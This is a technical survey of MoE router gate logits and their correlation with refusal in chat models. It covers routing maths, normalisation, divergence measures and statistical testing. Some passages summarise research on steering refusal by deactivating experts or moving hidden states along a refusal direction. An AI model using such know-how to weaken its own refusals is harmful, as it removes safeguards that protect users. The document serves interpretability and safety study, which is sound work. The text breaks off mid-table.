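# Gate logits in mixture-of-experts routers and their correlation with refusal and compliance in chat models

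## How a mixture-of-experts chat model routes tokens, and what counts as refusal

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of the many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in a layer. A small linear map in each layer, called the router or gate, computes a score for each expert, and the token goes to the experts with the highest scores. The raw scores are called gate logits. Developers adopted this design because it lets them make a model larger without a matching increase in computation per token. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024).

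Most of these models also have a chat version, which developers train further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a stage of training that teaches two open MoE models to refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. Refusal is a property of a whole answer, but routing happens once per token in every MoE layer, so a single answer leaves a numerical record of thousands of routing steps. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have asked whether that record helps predict whether the model will refuse and, if so, whether the experts themselves contribute to the refusal.

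### One layer, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its results to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer first runs attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, one network per layer does the feed-forward step for all tokens. An MoE layer replaces that network with $E$ networks called experts.

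Write $u$ for the token's vector in the residual stream and $h$ for the normalised copy that enters the feed-forward step, a list of $d$ numbers. The router is a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, and the gate logits are

$$z = Wh.$$

Each logit $z_i$ is the dot product of $h$ with the row for expert $i$, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

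$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{z_j}}.$$

Top-k selection keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest $p_i$, and only those experts run. Their outputs enter a weighted sum. The routing weights $\tilde p_i$ are the selected experts' $p_i$, each divided by their total. The layer then adds the sum to the residual stream:

$$u' = u + \sum_{i \in T} \tilde p_i \,\mathrm{Expert}_i(h).$$

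*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer this way for the models it studies, but leaves the final addition implicit.

The scoring step limits what gate logits can reveal. $W$ has $E$ rows, so the logits depend on at most $E$ directions in the $d$-dimensional hidden space, or 8 out of 4,096 in Mixtral. Any change to $h$ that $W$ maps to zero leaves that layer's logits unchanged, so the hidden state can hold information about refusal that the logits lack.

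Gate logits are also specific to a layer, since expert 7 in one layer has no relation to expert 7 in the next (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). The same word can take different routes in different sentences because attention has already mixed the context into $h$. Even a 100-token prompt produces 460,800 gate logits in gpt-oss-120b (100 tokens × 36 layers × 128 experts).

### What a gate logit means from model to model

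Models differ in how they convert gate logits to routing weights. For Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues set every logit outside the top two to minus infinity, then take the softmax. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), a paper on a Chinese version of Mixtral, describes the same gate as a softmax over all eight experts, followed by top-2 selection and division by the sum of the two selected weights. Both orders produce identical weights because the denominator of the first softmax cancels. The gpt-oss models also take the softmax over the selected experts only.

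OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead applies the softmax to all 64 experts and uses the resulting probabilities unchanged, so the weights of the eight selected experts sum to less than one (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). In such a layer, the logits of unselected experts still affect the output, because a high logit for an unselected expert lowers the weights of the selected ones.

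DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each logit to a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits. The router selects experts using $s_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a balancing term for expert $i$, but computes the routing weights from $s_i$ alone. A made-up layer with four experts, $k = 2$ and logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 illustrates the differences.

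| Rule | Experts selected | Routing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all, used as it stands (OLMoE) | 1 and 2 | 0.61, 0.22 |
| Softmax over the selected experts (Mixtral, gpt-oss) | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Sigmoid, normalised over the selected experts | 1 and 2 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| The same, with a balancing term of 0.2 on expert 3 (the DeepSeek-V3 rule) | 1 and 3 | 0.59, 0.41 |

Adding 3 to all four logits would change nothing in the two softmax rows, but it would move the plain sigmoid weights to 0.50 and 0.50. So if every logit in a layer rises by the same amount on harmful prompts, that layer's output changes in a sigmoid model but not in a softmax model. Comparing raw logits between prompts therefore requires knowing which kind of router produced them. In the last row of the table, the logits alone do not determine which experts run.

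Some routers also add a learned constant to each expert's score, so that $z = Wh + b$. An expert with a large constant gets a high score on almost any text, and only the variation around that level distinguishes one prompt from another.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Qwen models among them. A shared expert that is always active has no gate logit in the sense used here, so the routing scores of its own layer do not reflect any contribution it makes to refusal.

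### Why training pushes experts toward even use

Without a correction, routers tend to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without one, its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some tokens, but the others stayed almost unused. Collapse wastes memory, and it slows training when the experts sit on different processors, because the other processors must wait for the busiest one.

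The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts in the layer, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the routing probability that the batch gives that expert. If both quantities are shares that sum to one, the term equals 1 under perfectly even use and $N$ when one expert takes everything. Training lowers the term by moving probability away from busy experts. OLMoE uses it with a weight of 0.01.

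DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on its balancing terms instead. After each training step, the procedure lowers $b_i$ by a fixed amount if expert $i$ received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the method, reports far better balance than the extra loss gives, at nearly the same prediction quality. The method can fail in very sparse models. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 96 experts and one active per token, in which the balancing terms outweighed the router's scores so heavily that gate logits had no influence on where tokens went, and one expert received nearly 40 times its even share.

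Load balancing discourages a dedicated "refusal expert", because an expert that ran only on requests the model refuses would go unused on ordinary text, and the balancing loss penalises that. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this pressure keeps experts from specialising in general and may explain why earlier work found little specialisation. But the loss applies to the average over a batch, so an expert can still favour harmful requests if it also processes other text. How strongly it can favour them depends on the span over which developers balance. DeepSeek-V3 adds a very weak penalty on imbalance within a single text, while *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B balances over the global batch.

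A second extra loss, the router z-loss, often accompanies the first. It penalises large logits for numerical stability, not balance, but this also affects their scale. Fayyaz and colleagues note that logit ranges can differ between models, and even between layers of one model.

### The models in the studies

Most of the research uses seven open models. Fayyaz and colleagues list the experts per layer and $k$ for all of them. The layer counts for Mixtral and the two gpt-oss models come from their developers' papers, and those for the other four come from the models' published configuration files. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

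| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | k | Routed experts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 256 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | 512 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (the first is dense) | 64, plus shared experts | 6 | 1,664 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 36 | 128 | 4 | 4,608 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |

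The largest open models of 2026 are much sparser. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters by Deng's account. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the model's router scores 896 experts with a sigmoid and a correction term and picks 16, while two shared experts process every token.

### Refusal, compliance and the cases in between

A model refuses when it declines a request and complies when it answers in substance. A partial answer falls between the two, such as a general overview that omits the instructions the user asked for, or a warning followed by half of the answer. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model can also answer a harmful request, and both kinds of mismatch help distinguish the harmfulness of a request from the model's refusal to answer it.

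Chat models learn to refuse mostly after pretraining, the first, general stage of training. Muennighoff and colleagues tested OLMoE on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model scored 59.7 after pretraining, 84.1 after instruction tuning, and then 82.6 after preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Researchers label answers in several ways. The cheapest is phrase matching: a program searches the answer for stock wording such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." It misses a refusal in unusual words, and it counts as a refusal an answer that opens with an apology and then complies. A related measure needs no finished answer at all. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use a score from earlier work that compares the probability $q_t$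 of each possible next token $t$ over a small set $R$ of typical refusal tokens and over all the rest:

$$rs = \log \sum_{t \in R} q_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} q_t .$$

A positive value means a refusal token is the more likely opening. The score is continuous, which suits a correlation better than a yes-or-no label. However, it covers only the opening, and a model can switch between refusal and compliance later in the response.

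Many studies use another language model to label full answers. Marbut and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into refusal, full response and non-response, which covered incoherent text and answers that neither refused nor addressed the request. On 750 answers, GPT-4o agreed with six human raters 85% of the time on whether the model had given the harmful answer. Its labels were 96–100% consistent when it classified another 1,200 answers three times each, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

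Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, uses only two labels. "Restricted" covers any answer that refuses or otherwise fails to comply in a meaningful way, so a confused or evasive answer counts the same as a plain refusal. This matters most when an experimenter alters a model's routing, because the model may then produce nonsense, which would count as refusal. Random labelling errors usually weaken a correlation between gate logits and refusal, but errors that vary with the topic or the state of the model can create a false one.

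### The refusal direction and two hypotheses

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in dense chat models depends on a consistent direction in the hidden state. Marbut and colleagues describe this direction as the difference between the average hidden state on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones, and say that moving the hidden state along it affects whether the model refuses. Marbut and colleagues have since found such a direction in the MoE models gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. The outputs of single experts carry much of the signal, but the experts whose routing differs most between harmful and harmless prompts were poor indicators of it. The hidden state also contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers, so a refusal direction in an MoE model does not by itself show that the experts are involved.

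There is reason to expect some correlation between gate logits and refusal. If the vector $h$ that enters the router shifts by $v$ when the model is about to refuse, the gate logits shift by $Wv$, where $W$ is the router's weight matrix. Unless $W$ maps $v$ to zero, the logits then contain some information about the coming refusal, even if the choice of experts plays no part in producing it.

There are two competing hypotheses about what the routing does. The first is that refusal happens because tokens go to particular experts. Fayyaz and colleagues propose that some experts become "behaviorally entangled" with particular skills or tendencies. If so, the tokens of a harmful request would reach experts whose outputs push the residual stream toward refusal, and sending the same tokens to other experts would weaken that push.

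On the second view, the content of the request selects the experts, and the model computes refusal or compliance inside those experts. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RARE* that routing mainly allocates the processing a request needs, and that different behaviours arise along much the same routing path. The layer equations allow this because an expert is a nonlinear function of $h$, so it can produce quite different outputs for two hidden states that give nearly the same gate logits.

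If the request stays fixed and only the response changes, routing should change if it follows behaviour but barely change if it follows content. If it follows content, a correlation across a mixed set of prompts would mostly reflect the different subjects of harmful and harmless prompts. "Content" is a loose term here, because Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used nearly the same mix of experts for research papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy documents. They found clearer patterns in the routing of individual words and code indentation. *RouterInterp* (2026) also finds that a typical expert responds to features from many unrelated areas. Both hypotheses could be partly true. A few layers could route by behaviour while most route by content, and the balance could differ between Mixtral, which has 256 experts in all, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144.

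## Recording and comparing routing layer by layer

Deciding between these two hypotheses requires recording the routing and comparing the records. An experimenter usually attaches a hook, a small function that copies values while the model runs, to each router and then feeds the model a text. For every token in every MoE layer, the hook can store the gate logits, the routing weights, or just which experts were selected. Siddiky stores the selections in Mixtral. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare how four models route different languages and store the softmax probabilities of all experts.

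Logits are the most complete record of routing because, in a softmax model, they determine the weights and the selected experts, while a list of selected experts is not enough to recover the logits. Much of the careful work on these measurements concerns languages and tasks rather than refusal, but the formulas are the same.

### Putting gate logits on a common scale

Adding 3 to every logit in the earlier four-expert example left the softmax weights unchanged. The same holds for any constant $c$, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

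$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

So a higher raw logit for expert 7 on harmful prompts may mean that expert 7 gained on the others, or that all the logits rose together and the routing stayed the same. Before comparing prompts, an experimenter can subtract the layer's mean logit (centring) or take the log-softmax (log-normalising):

$$\hat z_i = z_i - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j} z_j, \qquad s_i = z_i - \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}.$$

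For the logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, −1.0), centring gives (1.375, 0.375, −0.125, −1.625) and log-normalising gives (−0.495, −1.495, −1.995, −3.495). Both preserve the gaps between experts, but they differ in how a rise in one expert's logit affects the other experts' scores. A small rise in the top logit lowers every other log-normalised score by 61% of that rise, because the top expert has probability 0.61, but lowers the other centred scores by only a quarter of it. Fayyaz and colleagues use log-softmax scores, which in their models typically lie between −15 and 0. Neither version equalises the spread of the logits across layers, so a difference of 0.5 can be large in one layer and trivial in another. In a sigmoid router, adding the same amount to every logit changes the output, so centring removes information that affects the result.

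In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a component's influence on routing as the variance, across experts, of the amounts it adds to their scores. They use variance because adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change the routing.

Zhang and colleagues check whether two runs of Mixtral route alike by computing the cosine distance between raw logit vectors, which can change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 3 to all four logits above gives a cosine distance of 0.27 between the old and new vectors, although the routing is the same. Doubling all four makes the softmax much sharper, but the distance is 0.

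### A logit can change without changing the output

Take the same four experts with $k = 2$ and raise only the third logit.

| Third logit | Experts selected | Weights, normalised over the selected experts | Weights, raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.609, 0.224 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 2 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.571, 0.210 |
| 1.1 | 1 and 3 | 0.711, 0.289 | 0.548, 0.223 |

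Raising expert 3's logit to 0.9 changes neither the selection nor the normalised weights, but at 1.1 expert 3 replaces expert 2. A logit can therefore carry information that the layer never uses, and a correlation between gate logits and refusal could come partly from the scores of experts that do not run.

OLMoE's rule, in the last column, is the exception. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V2-Lite as also using the raw probabilities, and Qwen3 and IBM's Granite models as normalising them. Under the raw rule, raising the third logit to 0.9 shrinks the combined expert output by about 6%.

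The total weight matters a good deal. Cheng and colleagues disabled the same half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite in several ways and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 9.00 in the intact model to 17.21 when the remaining weights were left unchanged, and to 258,621.64 when they were rescaled to sum to one. If a model does not normalise its weights, a hook that logs normalised weights records numbers the model never uses.

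Selections have the opposite fault of discarding the margin, so a change in the third logit from 0.99 to 1.01 counts as a complete swap of experts. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) describes a gpt-oss model with a very strong balancing loss, in which all 32 logits in a layer are nearly equal and the choice of four experts is "semi-random". Selection counts from such a model would be very noisy.

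### Which tokens to count

A chat model's attention is causal, so a token's routing can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt begins with the same 40 tokens of instructions, those tokens route identically for harmful and harmless requests (up to rounding). Suppose a 10-token request follows, and an expert's activation rate on the request is 0.10 higher when the request is harmful. Averaged over all 50 tokens, the difference is only 0.02.

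Li and colleagues found that the first token's scores follow a different pattern from other tokens' scores in the models they studied, so they leave it out of their main averages and report it separately.

Another option is to keep the routing for only the last token or last few tokens, by which point the model has read the whole request. Bandarkar and colleagues decided against this because routing varies more from token to token than hidden states do, depending on part of speech, token type and position. They average over the whole text instead. Their objection is weaker for chat prompts, which usually end in the same template markers. Any difference in routing at those markers must come from the context, since the tokens themselves are the same.

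Fayyaz and colleagues count routing only on the response, meaning the tokens after "Assistant:". They use teacher forcing, in which the model processes a response supplied by the experimenter instead of writing its own. This guarantees both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request, but the two contain different words, which also affect routing. Li and colleagues found that the scores contributed by token embeddings cluster by part of speech and that this direct influence falls quickly with depth, so the wording of a stock refusal should affect the early layers most directly. Response routing also comes too late to predict whether the model will refuse, since the answer has already begun.

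Some designs avoid the problem by comparing routing on identical words in different contexts. When Zhang and colleagues put a fixed prefix before a harmless request, they compare routing only on the tokens of the original request.

### Activation rate and risk difference

Let $A_{\ell,i}$ be the number of tokens in a set of texts for which the router in layer $\ell$ selects expert $i$, and $N$ the number of tokens in the set. The activation rate is

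$$p_{\ell,i} = \frac{A_{\ell,i}}{N}.$$

Fayyaz and colleagues pool tokens in this way, which gives long texts more influence. Bandarkar and colleagues compute a rate for each text and then average the rates. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) also averages routing probabilities within each document before combining documents. The two methods can give different results. If the router selects an expert for 50 of the 100 tokens in one prompt and none of the 10 tokens in another, the pooled rate is 0.45 and the average by prompt is 0.25. The average by prompt is usually the better match for refusal, because a model refuses or answers a whole prompt.

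An expert's high activation rate does not show that it is linked to behaviour. In *TEXAS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE's routing on problems it solves with its routing on problems it fails. Of the experts that a standard frequency-based method picked for a task, some were more active on the solved problems and others on the failed ones.

The contrast between two sets is the risk difference,

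$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = p^{(1)}_{\ell,i} - p^{(2)}_{\ell,i},$$

where the sets might be refusals and compliant answers. Each token selects exactly $k$ experts, so the activation rates in a layer sum to $k$ in both sets and the risk differences sum to zero. When one expert's rate rises, others in its layer must fall, whether or not they have anything to do with refusal.

The size of $\Delta$ also has to be judged against the average activation rate in the layer, $k/E$, which is 25% in Mixtral and 3.1% in GPT-OSS-120B. A risk difference of 0.03 is a modest shift in Mixtral but roughly doubles the rate of a typical expert in GPT-OSS-120B.

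Fayyaz and colleagues chose the risk difference over the odds ratio because ratios become unstable when counts are near zero. A change from 1 activation to 50 gives a huge ratio but may be noise. As a result, a rarely used expert gets a low rank even if it runs almost only on refusals. They also support their choice with a test of whether Qwen3 answers from a supplied document. Deactivating the 1,000 experts ranked highest by risk difference raised faithfulness from 81% to 97%, while deactivating the same number chosen by log-odds ratio lowered it to 78%. This is a good reason to use the risk difference for steering, but a weaker reason to use it for describing a correlation.

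Activation rate and risk difference don't reflect how much weight an expert receives. No routing measure captures the size of an expert's output, which may be small even when the expert is selected. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) addresses this with a score that multiplies routing weights by the activations of neurons inside the experts.

### Routing divergence, expert overlap and entropy

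Routing divergence compares all the experts in a layer at once. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two routing distributions, each summing to one, and let $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{E} P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{E} Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum for distributions with no expert in common. That maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.693 with natural logarithms. *RA-MoE* (2026) uses base 2. Zhang and colleagues report a value of 0.7072, so they cannot have used natural logarithms. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so a divergence of 0.04 appears as 0.20. Comparing values between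 papers without checking these conventions is risky.

The choice of input matters even more. Bandarkar and colleagues use softmax probabilities, while *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses selection frequencies. In the four-expert example, raising the third logit from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a base-2 divergence of 0.004 on probabilities and 0 on selections. Raising it to 1.1 gives 0.009 on probabilities and 0.5 on selections. Averaging over many tokens reduces the difference, but Bandarkar and colleagues still found that selection counts give sharper and more variable distributions.

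The order of operations also matters. Zhang and colleagues compute the divergence at each token and then average, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues average each text's routing and then compute the divergence. Suppose the router sends one text's first token to expert A and its second to expert B, and does the reverse for another text. The token-by-token divergence is 1, the maximum, but the divergence of the averages is 0 because averaging first discards the order in which the experts were used. Comparing token by token keeps that order but requires tokens that correspond, and the tenth word of a refusal has no natural counterpart in a compliant answer.

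Expert overlap is easier to read. Rank the experts in each layer by their total routing weight over a text, let $\mathcal{E}_r^{(\ell)}(x)$ be the top $r$ for text $x$, and average the number in common over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{Overlap}_r(x,x') = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\mathcal{E}_r^{(\ell)}(x)\cap \mathcal{E}_r^{(\ell)}(x')\right|.$$

Zhang and colleagues set $r = 8$ for every model, regardless of the model's own $k$. Two random sets of eight experts would share 2 on average in gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, but 0.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. In Mixtral the overlap would always be 8, because each layer has only eight experts. Overlap also ignores the experts' routing weights and their order within the top eight, and a near-tie between ranks 8 and 9 can change it.

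Entropy describes a single distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{E} p_i \log p_i, \qquad E_{\mathrm{eff}} = e^{H},$$

with natural logarithms. The effective number of experts $E_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 when one expert has all the probability and $E$ when all have equal shares. For the original four logits $H$ is 1.01 and $E_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 2.8, though only two experts run. Entropy says nothing about which experts are involved, so harmful and harmless prompts could use entirely different experts and have equal entropy.

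"Entropy" can refer to two different quantities. Bandarkar and colleagues compute the entropy at each token and then average, which measures how strongly the router favors particular experts for each token. The bilingual study computes the entropy of overall expert usage, which measures how widely a kind of text is spread across experts. If a router assigns each token to a single expert with certainty, but picks a different expert each time, its entropy is zero by the first measure and high by the second.

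### Comparing layers

Zhang and colleagues average both divergence and overlap over layers, which gives one number per comparison but can hide large differences between layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing for other languages diverges from English most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. When they compared medical and mathematical texts with general ones, the pattern was weaker and reversed, with divergence peaking in the middle layers. Two such profiles can have the same average. A single unusual layer can also distort the average. Phi-3.5-MoE sends every language to the same few experts in its first layer, so including that layer lowers the average divergence for every language.

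Even layer-by-layer plots need care, because routing entropy falls with depth in the models that Bandarkar and colleagues examined. The divergence has an equivalent form,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac12\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big) \;\le\; \log E - H_{\mathrm{avg}},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the mean entropy of $P$ and $Q$. The bound holds because no distribution over $E$ experts has an entropy above $\log E$. Flat distributions therefore leave little room for divergence, and later layers with more concentrated routing can score higher for that reason alone. Bandarkar and colleagues divide the divergence by $\log E - H_{\mathrm{avg}}$ to correct for this, and *RA-MoE* normalises by the same quantity.

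The correction can overshoot. With 128 experts and fully concentrated routing, the denominator is 7 in base 2. The divergence is at most 1, so the corrected value is at most about 0.14, even for two texts that share no experts. Showing both the plain and corrected curves is safer than relying on either alone.

Total selection counts cannot rank layers by importance. Siddiky divides each expert's count by the total for its layer, so every layer sums to 1, and he points out that these sums carry no information about importance. The raw totals do not help either, because every token selects $k$ experts in every layer, which makes each total $k$ times the number of tokens. Siddiky instead compares how concentrated the routing is in each layer, using entropy, the effective number of experts and the share of the busiest expert. However, these measures describe routing on one set of prompts, and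 a highly concentrated layer may route harmful and harmless prompts in the same way.

### Gradient scores

A gradient score estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to an expert's row in the router matrix. Siddiky runs the model on a prompt, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the token sequence, and averages the absolute derivatives over the $d$ entries of the row:

$$g_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\ell,ij}}\right|, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\ell,ij}} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,\ell,i}}\,h_{t,\ell,j}.$$

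The second formula is the chain rule, with $t$ running over tokens. Contributions from different tokens can therefore cancel before the absolute value is taken, and large hidden states inflate the score. In a model like Mixtral, a token contributes nothing to the score of an expert it was not routed to. The third logit in the example has a gradient of zero at 0.5 and at 0.9, although a slightly larger value would change which experts are selected. The loss is also the wrong one for studying refusal, because it measures how well the model predicts the text. A gradient of the refusal score $rs$ would be more relevant.

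Gradient scores can rank layers, and they look far more concentrated than selections. Siddiky found that, for a single harmful prompt, it took an average of 57.9 of Mixtral's 256 layer–expert pairs to cover 80% of the gradient total, compared with 154.3 pairs for the normalised selection counts. Part of that gap comes from how selections are counted. The normalised counts add up to 1 in every layer, and no expert can have more than half of that because each token selects two experts, so covering 80% of the selection total takes at least 52 pairs however concentrated the routing is.

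### Telling a difference from noise

The 10,000 tokens in two hundred 50-token prompts are not independent observations, because tokens in the same prompt share a subject and a context, and attention mixes that context into each of them. Bandarkar and colleagues drew 500 pairs of tokens from each text and counted the experts that each pair shared. The overlap was generally higher within non-English texts than within English ones, especially in the last layers, so a property of the whole text, such as its language, can shift the routing of all its tokens together.

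A standard formula gives the cost. If each prompt has $m$ tokens and the correlation between two tokens of the same prompt is $\rho$, then $N$ tokens are worth

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,700, and a test that ignores this understates the standard error by a factor of 2.4.

The remedy is to resample by prompt. A bootstrap draws whole prompts with replacement, keeping all the tokens of each, and recomputes the risk difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. If the data pair a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request, the bootstrap draws both together. A permutation test instead shuffles the labels of whole prompts and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.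 *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* stores its statistics per document, so they can be resampled this way without running the model again.

*RoMod* (2026) applies the permutation test to routing divergence in a model that detects anomalies in video. It shuffles the category labels of 23,582 clips 2,000 times, and every pair of categories reaches the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles, 0.0005. Several of these pairs still overlap substantially in the experts they use, which is possible because even a small difference becomes statistically significant with enough data.

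Testing more experts produces more false positives. If routing did not differ between refusals and compliant answers, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 230 of the 4,608 layer–expert pairs in GPT-OSS-120B and about 13 of the 256 in Mixtral. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00001 for GPT-OSS-120B. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a control experiment on OLMoE with five tests, in which two layers passed at the 5% level but only one passed the corrected threshold of 1%.

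Deng and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, where $m$ is now the number of tests, and finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,r/m$. It then accepts every expert up to that rank, which holds the expected share of false findings to 5%. Their design would carry over well to refusal. They compute one activation rate per answer and compare solved and failed problems with Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. They then correct over all layer–expert pairs and drop experts that pass but rarely run.

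Experts are not independent either. Risk differences within a layer sum to zero, and Li and colleagues found that the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually affect later routing more than attention outputs do, so a difference that appears in 20 layers may have started in one of them. The expected number of false positives is still 230, but this dependence means the actual number can be far higher or lower in a given dataset. A permutation test can account for the dependence by recording only the largest risk difference among all 4,608 pairs in each shuffle, then comparing each observed difference with those maxima. This also needs fewer shuffles, since meeting the Bonferroni threshold expert by expert would take more than 90,000.

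Correction does not remove the bias from selecting the expert with the largest risk difference. If every true risk difference were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.01, the most extreme of 4,608 independent estimates would still be expected to lie nearly 0.04 from zero. Reporting that expert's risk difference from the same prompts used to select it would be reporting noise. Siddiky's classification of experts, which he calls a heuristic filter, has this weakness because it rests on ten prompts per group and on thresholds he chose by inspecting the scores.

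The difference in routing should be measured on held-out prompts that were not used to select the experts, as *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* does with its discovery and validation texts. Keeping only experts that rank highly in many resampled sets of prompts also helps, but does not replace fresh data. A classifier that combines the logits of many experts must also be tested on held-out prompts, because with 4,608 inputs and a few hundred prompts it can fit almost any set of labels.

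## Routing differences between harmful and harmless prompts

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in vocabulary, phrasing and subject, and routers respond to all of these. Some difference in routing would therefore appear even in a model that never refuses. Its size would depend on which features determine routing in ordinary text.

### What routers follow

Early work on Mixtral suggested that routing depends more on grammar and vocabulary than on subject, although Jiang and colleagues saw a mild exception for mathematics problems. According to Siddiky, they also found that neighbouring tokens go to the same expert more often in layers 15 and 31 than in layer 0. Runs of tokens sent to the same expert make chance differences between small sets of prompts larger, because each run adds several selections of that expert at once.

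Later work supports the emphasis on grammar. Function words such as "the" and "of" are also the most common words, so a router might separate them by frequency alone. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests this by adding a group of very common content words, such as "time" and "city". At all eight layers, grouping tokens by grammatical role matched the routing better than grouping them by frequency, and the gap tended to widen in deeper layers.

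*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain" experts, which favour particular subjects, from "driver" experts, which have a strong causal effect on the output. On exam questions from many fields, the domain experts responded to words like "treaty" and "hypertension", and the driver experts to "what", "how", "because" and "therefore". Many harmful test prompts ask for instructions, so the harmful set may contain more "how" questions than the harmless one. If so, driver-expert activation could differ between the two sets because of phrasing alone.

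*RouterInterp* measures how well vocabulary predicts routing. Its simplest predictor is a lookup table that uses the current token to guess whether an expert will be selected. The paper scores predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Always guessing "selected" would score about 0.22 in both models tested, because an expert handles one token in eight on average.

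| Predictor | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Features of the residual stream | 0.74 | 0.73 |

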